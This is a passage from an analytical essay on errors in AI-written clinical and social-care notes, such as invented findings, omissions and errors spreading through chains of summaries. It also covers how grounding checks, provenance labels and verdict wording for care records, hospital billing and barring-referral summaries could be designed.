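| Diagnosis left out | 53 | 22 | The doctor suggests gastroenteritis, and the note gives only the advice |
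| Invented dates | 44 | 17 | "Yesterday" becomes a calendar date |
| Conversation written up as an examination | 42 | 10 | A telephone consultation produces examination findings |
| Planned tests recorded as done | 32 | 11 | A heart tracing still to be booked appears as performed that day |

The scribes had no access to a patient record, which in a working clinic would often supply the name, sex and date. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of affected notes to 24.8%.

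Two of the three products wrote examination findings for telephone consultations. In one call, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. The note still had a physical examination section describing the rash. American doctors once had a financial reason to document examinations they had not done. That incentive doesn't apply to software, but perhaps the scribes fill in the section because the notes they imitate usually have one. The result looks the same in the file as a doctor's template, and a grounding check would pass a summary that repeats it.

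The 31.3% depends heavily on how strict the reviewers were. The researchers had one of the two reviewing models rejudge 1,295 of the possible errors, from 115 notes, under a looser instruction to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. It confirmed 79.0% of them, compared with 9.3% under the strict instruction. The share of the 115 notes with at least one confirmed error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%.

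Two clinicians also checked samples of the surviving findings. One, an author of the study, upheld 20 of 21, and the other, who was not involved in the study, upheld 12 of 12. But they also reviewed 13 possible errors that the models had rejected, and judged all of them genuine. The models may have been too strict, or the clinicians may have tended to agree with whatever they were shown.

None of this shows whether an AI scribe does better or worse than a person, because the study had no notes written by clinicians about the same consultations. Weiner, Wang and colleagues found at least one error in 90% of the doctors' notes they compared with secret recordings, which is far higher than the 31.3% but close to the 96.5%. A fair comparison has to apply one standard to both kinds of note. *One note in three* cites a study in which the maker of an AI scribe did this and found invented content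 in 31% of the AI-written notes and 20% of the physicians' notes on the same visits. That study used a single yes-or-no rating, and the maker had an interest in the result.

While the transcript exists, a second model can compare the draft note with it. *One note in three* reports results from its companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Model judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 at telling notes with added or altered content from clean ones, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when something was missing.

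Even an addition can be hard to catch if its words occur in the transcript. In one consultation, a clinician proposed a thumb splint, then immediately changed their mind and chose a wrist brace. Two of the products recorded the thumb splint as fitted. A judge that searches the transcript for "thumb" will find support for that statement unless it also reads the next sentence.

### Hourly reports made from video

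Video can capture care that nobody talks about. *TRACER* (Durante, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for intensive-care rooms at Stanford Hospital, each with two wall-mounted cameras. For every minute of footage, one model marks which of 15 actions took place and writes a short caption. A second model combines each hour's 60 minute-by-minute records with that hour's medication data into a written report. When a clinician asks about the patient's stay, a third model searches the reports, the minute-by-minute records, the video and the medical record for an answer.

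One model's reports serve as evidence for another, so Durante and colleagues audited ten of these reports. They extracted 153 claims and compared each with the minute records and the medication log. These clearly supported 129 claims (84.3%). Of the 24 errors, 12 were claims whose times only partly matched the records. Another six concerned movement or contact, such as calling a busy period quiet.

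The remaining six errors were about medication. Whenever a report named a drug, the drug, dose, route and time were all correct. But three of the ten reports stated that staff had given no medication during the hour, although the model had received a log of medication given in that hour. Each of the three repeated the false statement in a later section on how the patient's activity related to medication, so three mistakes counted as six errors. The reports were therefore much more reliable when they stated that a drug had been given than when they stated that none had. The audit also could not detect omissions.

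This comparison was itself a grounding check, since it tested the reports against the minute records and not the video. The records also contain errors. On 397 hand-labelled clips, 74.5% of the actions marked by the model that wrote the records were correct, and the model detected 53.3% of the actions that took place. The clips came from livelier stretches than usual. Most actions are rarer in ordinary footage, so a larger share of the marked actions there would probably be false.

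The list of actions is promising for the care home's turning chart because it includes a patient changing position in bed and a clinician touching the patient. If both were marked in the same minute at two o'clock, that would be good evidence of a turn. But nearly half of all actions are missed, so a night with no marked turns would be weak evidence that the carers never came. In TRACER, a clinician can click on a cited time and watch that minute of video, which is better evidence than any report. This requires the hospital to keep the footage, and few residents would want a camera over their bed.

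### What social workers correct

*What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) reports that dozens of English councils are piloting AI note-taking in social care. At the CELCIS webinar, Oliver Bruff presented 39 interviews that the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, carried out in England and Scotland, mostly with social workers who used such tools. Many were enthusiastic, and some said they could keep to normal working hours for the first time in years, but even the enthusiasts had found errors.

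The most serious error was a note describing symptoms of suicidal thinking that nobody had mentioned in the conversation. The social worker noticed and deleted the description before the note reached the council's system. Other social workers corrected wrong names, or removed remarks about the weather or a pet from notes that should have focused on how the parents' arguments were distressing the child. One called the tool's language about children "horrific" and spent a lot of time rewriting it.

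A grounding check against the transcript should catch the invented suicidal thinking. It would pass the remark about the weather, because someone did make it, and it doesn't test whether the parents' arguments deserved more space. It would also pass cold or demeaning wording if the facts were right. Software can't take over most of these corrections, because they depend on knowing the child and what the record is for.

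Staff vary widely in how carefully they check drafts. Some of the social workers went through each draft line by line, and a few of those saved no time. Others skimmed the draft for two minutes and pasted it into the file. None of them thought that errors remained in their own records, but several worried about errors in their colleagues' records, and those beliefs can't both be right across a whole department.

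Employers mostly measure time saved rather than accuracy. The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), a press release of 20 November, reports that in a Swindon pilot the time needed to write up an assessment fell from 4 hours to 1.5, and the assessment conversation from 1.5 hours to 30 minutes. These savings are large, but they aren't evidence of accuracy. The shorter conversation also gives the recording less to capture, unless the lost hour had been spent typing. Global Government Forum's *Scribe and prejudice?*, an article on the Ada Lovelace study, reports that councils have no detailed comparison of how accurate or biased the different tools are, but acknowledges that the tools may still do as well as an overstretched social worker.

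The guidance that the press release announced, the Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), is non-statutory and covers both children's and adults' services in England. It sets out principles on governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight, which leaves much of the work of catching errors to the person who approves the note.

Some staff also use general chatbots their employer has not supplied. In research for Social Work England's *The emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work*, 24% of respondents said they had used generative AI without direction from their employer. Even officially approved use can lack oversight. The US Department of Veterans Affairs lets clinicians use chatbots with patient information, but its inspector general warned in January 2026 that the department's health service had no formal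 way to identify, track or resolve the risks.

### Fuller notes and higher bills

In the United States, AI scribes have revived the dispute about billing, because one health system's revenue per provider rose after it introduced them. Revenue figures can't show whether the notes are true. Revenue can rise because doctors who type less see more patients, because the notes now include work that doctors used to leave out, or because the notes describe more than happened.

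A recording could distinguish between the last two explanations, as it did when Weiner, Wang and colleagues compared the billing levels that doctors' notes and secret recordings justified. If someone repeated this with AI-written notes and the two levels matched, the extra revenue per visit would reflect real work. If the notes supported a higher level than the recordings, the scribe would be inflating the bill, even if no one intended it.

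For billing, errors that turn a possibility into a decision now deserve more attention than invented examinations, because the doctor's decisions count towards the level of an American office visit and examinations no longer do. In *One note in three*, one scribe listed a choice between two antibiotics as two prescriptions. The study did not work out billing levels, so it can't show how often such an error would change the fee.

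### What no recording contains

A sound recording of the doctor's visit to the care home might contain a few seconds of silence where the doctor listened to the resident's chest or looked at the rash on her leg. Carers turning her at night can be just as quiet, especially if they are trying not to wake her. She slipped from her chair on 19 October between visits, when no recorder was running.

The statement about her daughter came out of a meeting that the daughter didn't attend. A recording of the meeting would contain a member of staff saying that the daughter had disengaged, and a note made from it would reproduce that opinion faithfully. A recording of the daughter's telephone call to the home would be more useful, because it would establish whether she had said that she couldn't come on weekdays, though not whether that was true.

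People also speak differently when they know a device is listening. Social workers told the Ada Lovelace researchers that some children were uneasy about being recorded because of bad experiences in police interviews. Some social workers said they would not use the tools with people who have paranoia or schizophrenia. The people with recordings in their files are therefore not a random selection, and a service that tests its tool only on recorded conversations will not learn how it performs for everyone else.

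Staff may change how they speak too. A doctor who knows that the scribe writes down only spoken words has to say "lungs clear" aloud, which is harmless if the doctor has listened to the lungs. A manager worried about complaints might tell carers to say, while the device is running, that they have explained the risks of bed rails and that the family understands. The clinic staff Garfinkel and Bittner studied compiled their folders for readers who might later question them. People who know that the recording is the record can choose what they say with such readers in mind.

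The recording may also be poor where it matters most. Bruff pointed to research in which transcription tools performed worse for people with some accents or with speech impediments. A resident who slurs her words after a stroke is likely to be inaudible more often than her doctor, and the aspirin allergy came from an inaudible answer.

Finally, services often delete the audio once someone has approved the note, which protects privacy and saves storage. After that, the AI-written note is the only account of the conversation. *One note in three* used transcripts to find an allergy in a note that nobody had mentioned in the conversation. A hospital that has deleted its own transcripts can't run the same check on last year's notes.

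### AI-written text as later evidence

Suppose an AI scribe invents an aspirin allergy and the doctor approves the note after a quick look, so the allergy enters the file under the doctor's name. Six months later, another model includes the allergy in a summary of the file, and the grounding check marks it as supported because it appears in the note. The summary goes into a referral letter, and a clerk at the hospital copies the allergy into the hospital's system. The next check finds it in the note, the letter and the hospital record. By the earlier arithmetic on copied entries, the letter and the hospital record add no evidence to the note, which was false. If the patient later has a suspected heart attack, they might not get aspirin because of the recorded allergy.

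This loop occurs on a small scale in TRACER's hourly reports, where a false "no medication" in one section became the basis for a statement in another. It can also cross from one institution to another. In Britain, the Disclosure and Barring Service decides who may not work with children or vulnerable adults, largely from referrals by employers and others. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the service's caseworkers now receive an AI-written summary with every referral, about 1,200 a month, and that nobody has published how accurate the summaries are. If a referral quotes case notes drafted by an AI scribe, two models will have processed the information before the caseworker reads it.

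Errors can build up over such a chain even when every check gives a good result. If each rewriting makes 2% of the true statements false and never corrects a false one, about 90% (0.98⁵) of the original statements are still true after five rewritings. But a check that compares each version with the one before it would find at least 98% of the statements supported every time, because errors from earlier rounds are now part of the source.

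A reader who knew which entries a model had drafted could treat them more cautiously, but that information is easily lost. In Dumfries and Galloway, staff have to edit every draft and take responsibility for it before copying it into the council's system. Line managers then check that the records are personal to the child or family and don't look as though AI wrote them. This probably makes the records better to read, but it also removes wording that would suggest a model drafted them. Unless the system stores the origin of the text separately, a later reader or grounding check will treat the note as the social worker's own account.

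## Designing the check and wording its result

A developer should first make the system store each entry's provenance (who made it, when, how and from what earlier text), because the rest of the design depends on it.

### Labels and copies

Each entry needs one label for where it came from and another for its kind: measured value, act said to have been done, reported speech, judgment, or text supplied to meet a requirement. *ARISMA* (2026), a guideline for literature reviews done with AI, has researchers record which fields AI filled in, which a person entered, and which someone confirmed against the source. The same labels would suit care notes, as long as readers don't take "confirmed against the source" to mean that events happened as described. A carer who checks an AI draft against a transcript can confirm only what people said.

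Labelling every entry with a language model would be expensive and would add errors. A developer can instead label most entries by the form they appear on, since every initial on a turning chart is a claim that staff turned the resident. Text entered because a field is required is harder to label, and someone who knows the home has to point out which boxes staff can't leave empty. Free text also needs an "unknown" label. Otherwise, a note whose history the system has lost will be treated as one a person wrote.

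Before counting support, the check should merge all copies of an entry into one observation. It should also keep a list of where and when each copy appeared, as evidence of copying.

The check can count one source twice or wrongly merge separate observations. The question-answering system built by Ahmed and colleagues grades its evidence gold, silver or bronze. A fact is graded silver if several documents agree on it or several models extracted it. But two models that read the same abstract are relying on one source, and in a care file this rule would upgrade a false entry as soon as a second model extracted it. A carer who types "settled night" on three nights, however, has made three observations in identical words. The check should merge entries only when an editing log shows copying or a long passage matches, and mark shorter matches as possible copies.

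### Searching for the opposite

A search for text similar to "staff turned her at 2:00" will find the turning chart. It will probably miss the ambulance record, which doesn't mention turning. The check therefore also needs to search for entries the file would contain if the statement were false. Someone who knows the work can list these entries once for each type of statement. For a turn, the list would include any entry that places the resident somewhere else at the time. For "no falls", it would include indirect signs of a fall, such as a dressing.

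Searching the record more thoroughly also produces false conflicts. For example, two recorded weights may differ because one carer weighed the resident with shoes on. If a writer has corrected an earlier entry, the check should use the correction. Otherwise, it should show both entries with their dates and let a person decide.

If neither search finds anything, the result should be "unknown", unless someone has established that staff nearly always record that kind of event. The wording also has to distinguish a blank from a recorded negative, because a summarising model can easily turn an empty allergy box into "no known allergies", which suggests that somebody asked. A nurse about to give antibiotics can't do much with "unknown". "No allergy recorded; ask her or her daughter" is just as honest and gives the nurse a next step.

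For statements that could do serious harm if wrong, such as an allergy, the dose of a blood thinner or an allegation of abuse, the check should look for independent evidence. If it finds none, it should refer the statement to a person and leave it in the record in the meantime. A wrongly recorded allergy can keep a patient from getting a drug they need, but ignoring a real one can kill them. A person has to weigh these risks because a rule about evidence can't.

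Finally, the person described should be able to dispute an entry. The system should store the dispute with the entry, because a search may never reach a separate complaints folder, and any summary that uses the entry should mention the dispute. A dispute shouldn't erase anything, because people can be wrong about their own care, and in a safeguarding case the person objecting may be the one who did the harm. A resident with dementia will usually need somebody to object for them. In the care-home example, that would be the resident's daughter, whom the file describes as disengaged.

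### How readers use citations and verdicts

Readers may not check the citations they are given. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people put questions to a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer. The answers came with no citation, one or five, and some participants got citations taken at random from other people's questions. Citations raised trust, but five raised it no more than one. Random citations also raised it, though less than relevant ones did. Participants could see where a citation led by moving the mouse over it, but they did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations (just under 10%).

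In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 11% of chatbot users said they never verify the chatbot's answers, and 25% said they decide whether to verify based on what is at stake. The participants were paid volunteers asking whatever came to mind, and a nurse has more reason to check.

A written verdict can make readers worse at finding errors. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three news articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could check them against the whole article, another could check them against the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third had only a second AI's explanation of whether the answer was right.

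The published averages allow an estimate of how many wrong answers each group accepted. If h is the share of correct answers accepted and m the share of wrong ones, then

acceptance = 0.7h + 0.3m, and accuracy = 0.7h + 0.3(1 − m).

Subtracting the second from the first gives m = (acceptance − accuracy + 0.3) / 0.6. The last two rows of the table come from this calculation.

| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
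|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Judgments that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Wrong answers accepted (estimate) | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Correct answers rejected (estimate) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who read the explanation accepted more than half of the wrong answers. They also trusted the answering system more than the other groups did, although they did not trust the explanation more than the other groups trusted their paragraphs or articles.

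The explaining model was instructed to justify each answer and only sometimes objected to a wrong one. A judge that could reject answers would have misled people less, but it would still approve a statement that matched a false record.

Showing readers the source passage worked well in this experiment, where the articles were true. When staff have falsely completed a turning chart, the passage helps only if the reader can also see how they filled it in. Selecting the wrong passage also does harm. *HoT* (2025), which tests highlighted facts as an aid to checking AI answers, cites earlier research in which good highlights saved readers time and poor ones made them less accurate.

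People who check sources professionally seem to want AI to help them without making the decision for them. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) reports that fewer than 10% of academic reviewers wanted to leave citation checking entirely to AI, and recommends showing whether anyone has independently verified a citation against its source.

### Wording the verdict

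"Supported" can cover very different findings. A model checked 200 claims from Ahmed and colleagues' system against the abstracts cited for them. The abstracts directly backed 53% of the claims and contradicted 1%. For the rest, the abstracts were on the right topic but didn't state the claim. The paper's summary reports this as 99% "claim-support agreement", which a reader would probably take to mean that the sources stated 99% of the claims.

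A better verdict states who recorded the statement and on what kind of form, what conflicts with it, and whether any evidence comes from another source. Few readers open a citation, so the most important of these details belongs in the summary sentence itself. For example, "The night chart shows turns every two hours" takes no longer to read than "staff repositioned her every two hours", and it is still true even if staff did not turn her.

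The table gives new wording for the four verdicts on the care-home resident. The new wording applies if the file contains the clues discussed earlier, such as the times when carers saved their entries.

| Statement that the old check marked "supported" | New wording |
|---|---|
| Her lungs were clear at the doctor's last visit. | Recorded by the doctor at a visit about a rash. The examination paragraph matches last month's note word for word. No other entry about her chest that day. |
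| Staff repositioned her every two hours overnight. | Recorded by the night staff on a timed form; no independent evidence. They saved the entries for midnight, 2:00 and 4:00 within three minutes of each other, shortly before 6:00. |
| She had no falls in October. | Stated in the monthly review, on a form that requires an answer. No incident form found, but the home has not tested how many falls its forms capture. A note of 19 October mentions a skin tear and gives no cause. |
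| Her daughter has disengaged from care planning. | A staff member's opinion, from a meeting the daughter did not attend. The file also shows that she visits every Sunday and has said she can't come on weekdays. No record that anyone asked her about this. |

None of the new verdicts means that a statement is false. The doctor may have listened to her chest and reused last month's words because nothing had changed. A hospital doctor deciding about antibiotics can now see that it would be wise to listen again.

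Night staff may read "no independent evidence" as an accusation, and a relative may take it as proof of neglect, even though it applies to almost everything that one person does alone in a room. The phrase also leaves unclear whether the check searched other records and found nothing or had no other records to search. In the second case, "The home has no other record of night care" is clearer.

None of the experiments above tested wording like this. Before adopting it, a home could give staff summaries with planted errors, some labelled "supported" and some carrying the longer text. It could then count the false statements staff catch and the true ones they start to doubt. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, the people who saw only paragraphs caught the most errors but also rejected the most correct answers.

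### A proposal for controls before hospital billing

Smith and Judeh designed controls for American hospitals to use after staff have assigned billing codes and before the hospital sends the claim. By then, AI tools may have drafted the note, summarised it and suggested codes. The record is nearly final, but staff can often still find the original material and correct mistakes.

Smith and Judeh give the example of a 34-year-old woman with a blood clot in the lung. She takes contraceptive pills and became breathless after a long flight. An AI-written note shortens this to "Pulmonary embolism. Started on anticoagulation". Nothing in the note is false, but it omits the likely causes and the severity, and the next doctor may see only this version. Smith and Judeh call this clinically meaningful loss. They also want to catch unsupported additions and errors that spread from one document to the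 next.

The controls have five parts. A group led by physicians decides what each AI tool may do and when to stop using it. Reviewers see the source behind each generated statement, especially diagnoses. The hospital tracks changes to models, prompts and templates. Staff check a sample of records for errors and investigate if the error rate passes a set limit. The hospital also keeps the AI drafts and the edits, so that an auditor can see which words came from the software and what the clinician changed. Hospitals lose this information when they store only the approved note.

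Smith and Judeh suggest starting with one tool in one high-risk area. If the controls work, reviewers should at first send doctors more justified questions about unclear notes, and the hospital should later see fewer corrections and refused claims. If neither happens, they advise spending the effort elsewhere.

Nobody has yet tested the proposal. It assumes the staff of a large hospital and the American billing system. One of the two affiliations on the paper is a company, Accuity Delivery Systems. The controls check only the file, so they would pass a recorded examination that never took place. A drop in refused claims would not reveal the false record either, because the insurer reads the same note. Clinicians, documentation specialists and coders have defined rights to decide what the record should contain, but the patient has none. A care home's turning chart would usually not reach this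 kind of review, because nobody bills for each turn.

### Summaries of safeguarding referrals

The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) uses AI to summarise barring referrals, so these design rules can be tried on a working system. In mid-October 2026, DBS published a record of the tool under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which UK public bodies use to report on such tools. Illingworth quotes the record's main passages.

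According to the record, one model searches the documents, another captions images, and a third writes a summary that cites the source document for each point. Caseworkers still review the evidence and make every decision. Automated checks test whether the summary follows from the retrieved text and adds nothing to it. DBS tried the tool on invented data, then on 15 redacted cases of up to 60 pages each, then on about 140 real ones.

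The record gives no accuracy figure, so an outsider can't tell how many of those 140 summaries were wrong or incomplete. Even if none had a serious error, the true rate could still be about 2% (3/140), or roughly 26 faulty summaries a month at 1,200 monthly referrals. The Home Office released somewhat more about a similar tool for asylum cases. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) cites the Home Office's evaluation summary, which showed that 23% of caseworkers lacked full confidence in the output, though that figure doesn't measure accuracy either.

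The citations are a good start on provenance because a caseworker can open the document behind each point, but it also matters who wrote that document. DBS explains in its guidance that employers have a legal duty to refer people in certain circumstances, and Illingworth notes that they can be fined up to £5,000 for failing to do so without reasonable justification. An employer in doubt therefore has a reason to refer, and one who has dismissed somebody has a reason to describe events in a way that justifies the dismissal. DBS's *How to make a good quality barring referral* tells employers that a good referral enables "accurate and appropriate barring decisions". None of the safeguards Illingworth quotes tests whether an employer's account is true or labels it as the employer's version.

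Those safeguards also don't deal with repetition. Suppose a colleague reports that a carer slapped a resident. The employer's investigation quotes the colleague, the dismissal letter quotes the investigation, and the referral form quotes the letter. A summary could cite four documents for what one person reported seeing.

The automated checks don't search for contradictions or omissions. As Illingworth points out, the system could miss a whole page of a referral and still produce a summary that passes both checks, with working citations. If the missing page held another resident's complaint, a caseworker relying on the summary might close the case. And if the writing model works from a caption instead of the photograph, a check against the caption can't catch a bruise that the captioning model missed.

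DBS gives people a better chance to contest the record. It sends anyone it proposes to bar the information it relies on and gives them eight weeks to respond. Tribunals can also examine the facts. In *AA v Disclosure and Barring Service* (2025), an Upper Tribunal judge found that a barring decision rested on mistakes of fact and sent the case back. In *CD v Disclosure and Barring Service* (2025), the same tribunal heard a barred woman's evidence that she had acted in self-defence and assessed it for itself, though it found the bar proportionate. These rulings show how a person can challenge a file, but they aren't evidence about the summaries because both came about a year or more before DBS published its record of the tool.

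This protection applies only when DBS proposes a bar. If a faulty summary leads a caseworker to close the case instead, DBS sends no letter, and the resident who was slapped may never learn that anyone considered a bar.

DBS recognises the risk that caseworkers will rely too much on the summaries. Its remedies include training, management oversight, sample checks and mandatory review of the source material. Mandatory review would catch most omissions if caseworkers read every page before looking at the summary. About 16 caseworkers each handle some 75 cases a month, which leaves around two hours per case, enough for a short referral but perhaps not for a long one. DBS could test whether this review works by having a second caseworker read a random sample of referrals without the summary, then publishing how often the two disagreed and why. DBS already tells people who use AI to write to it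 that such tools can "invent facts that are not true" and that they must check everything.

### Cost, warnings and prejudice

A manager may object that all this takes more time than the summary saves. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) reports a small pilot with three physicians and 24 cases. The physicians changed only about 8% of each AI draft, but their reviews took as long as before because they still had to verify everything.

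The solution is to verify fewer statements, chosen by how much harm an error could do. Suppose a home with 40 residents produces a monthly summary of 20 statements for each resident. Checking all 800 statements by hand at two and a half minutes each, about the pace of VeriFact's clinicians, would take 33 hours. If one statement in ten could do serious harm, checking those 80 would take 3 hours and 20 minutes. The home would still miss some errors in the other 720.

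Warnings are harder to design. Bronze evidence, meaning evidence that one model had found in one source, made up 89% of what Ahmed and colleagues' system retrieved. Their sources were published medical literature, and a care home's notes probably contain even less independent confirmation. If nine statements in ten carry the same warning, staff will stop reading it. One line at the top of the summary, such as "From the home's own notes unless marked", would be better. The summary could then mark only conflicts, serious statements that nobody has checked, and the few statements with independent evidence. Some readers will skip the top line, which is another reason to write "the night chart shows" in the sentence itself.

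The check could also reproduce prejudice. A developer might use the entries that managers later corrected to train it to give some writers' entries more weight than others. If managers look harder for mistakes by agency carers, the system will learn to give agency carers' entries less weight. If staff tend to dismiss relatives who complain, it will learn to discount those complaints too. The social work teams that Wastell and colleagues observed already treated anonymous callers as malicious, and software would apply the same assumption to every case.

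A safer rule is to ignore who the writer is and weigh whether they saw the event, how soon afterwards they wrote it down, and whether the form forced an answer. By these tests, a daughter who saw her mother slip is a better source than a manager who was at home that day. Training still matters for some statements, since anyone can see that a woman is on the floor, but a relative can't judge whether her lungs are clear.

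This rule can still disadvantage some staff. Carers on understaffed nights are more likely to save their charts in a batch, and if those carers are mostly agency staff, the check will flag agency entries more often. Some of those flags will be right. To find out how many are wrong, the home can take entries confirmed by independent observation and compare how often the check flags them for agency and permanent staff. It can also run the check twice on an invented file in which someone reports finding the resident on the floor, naming a nurse as the writer the first time and the resident's daughter the second. If the verdict changes, it depends on who wrote the report.
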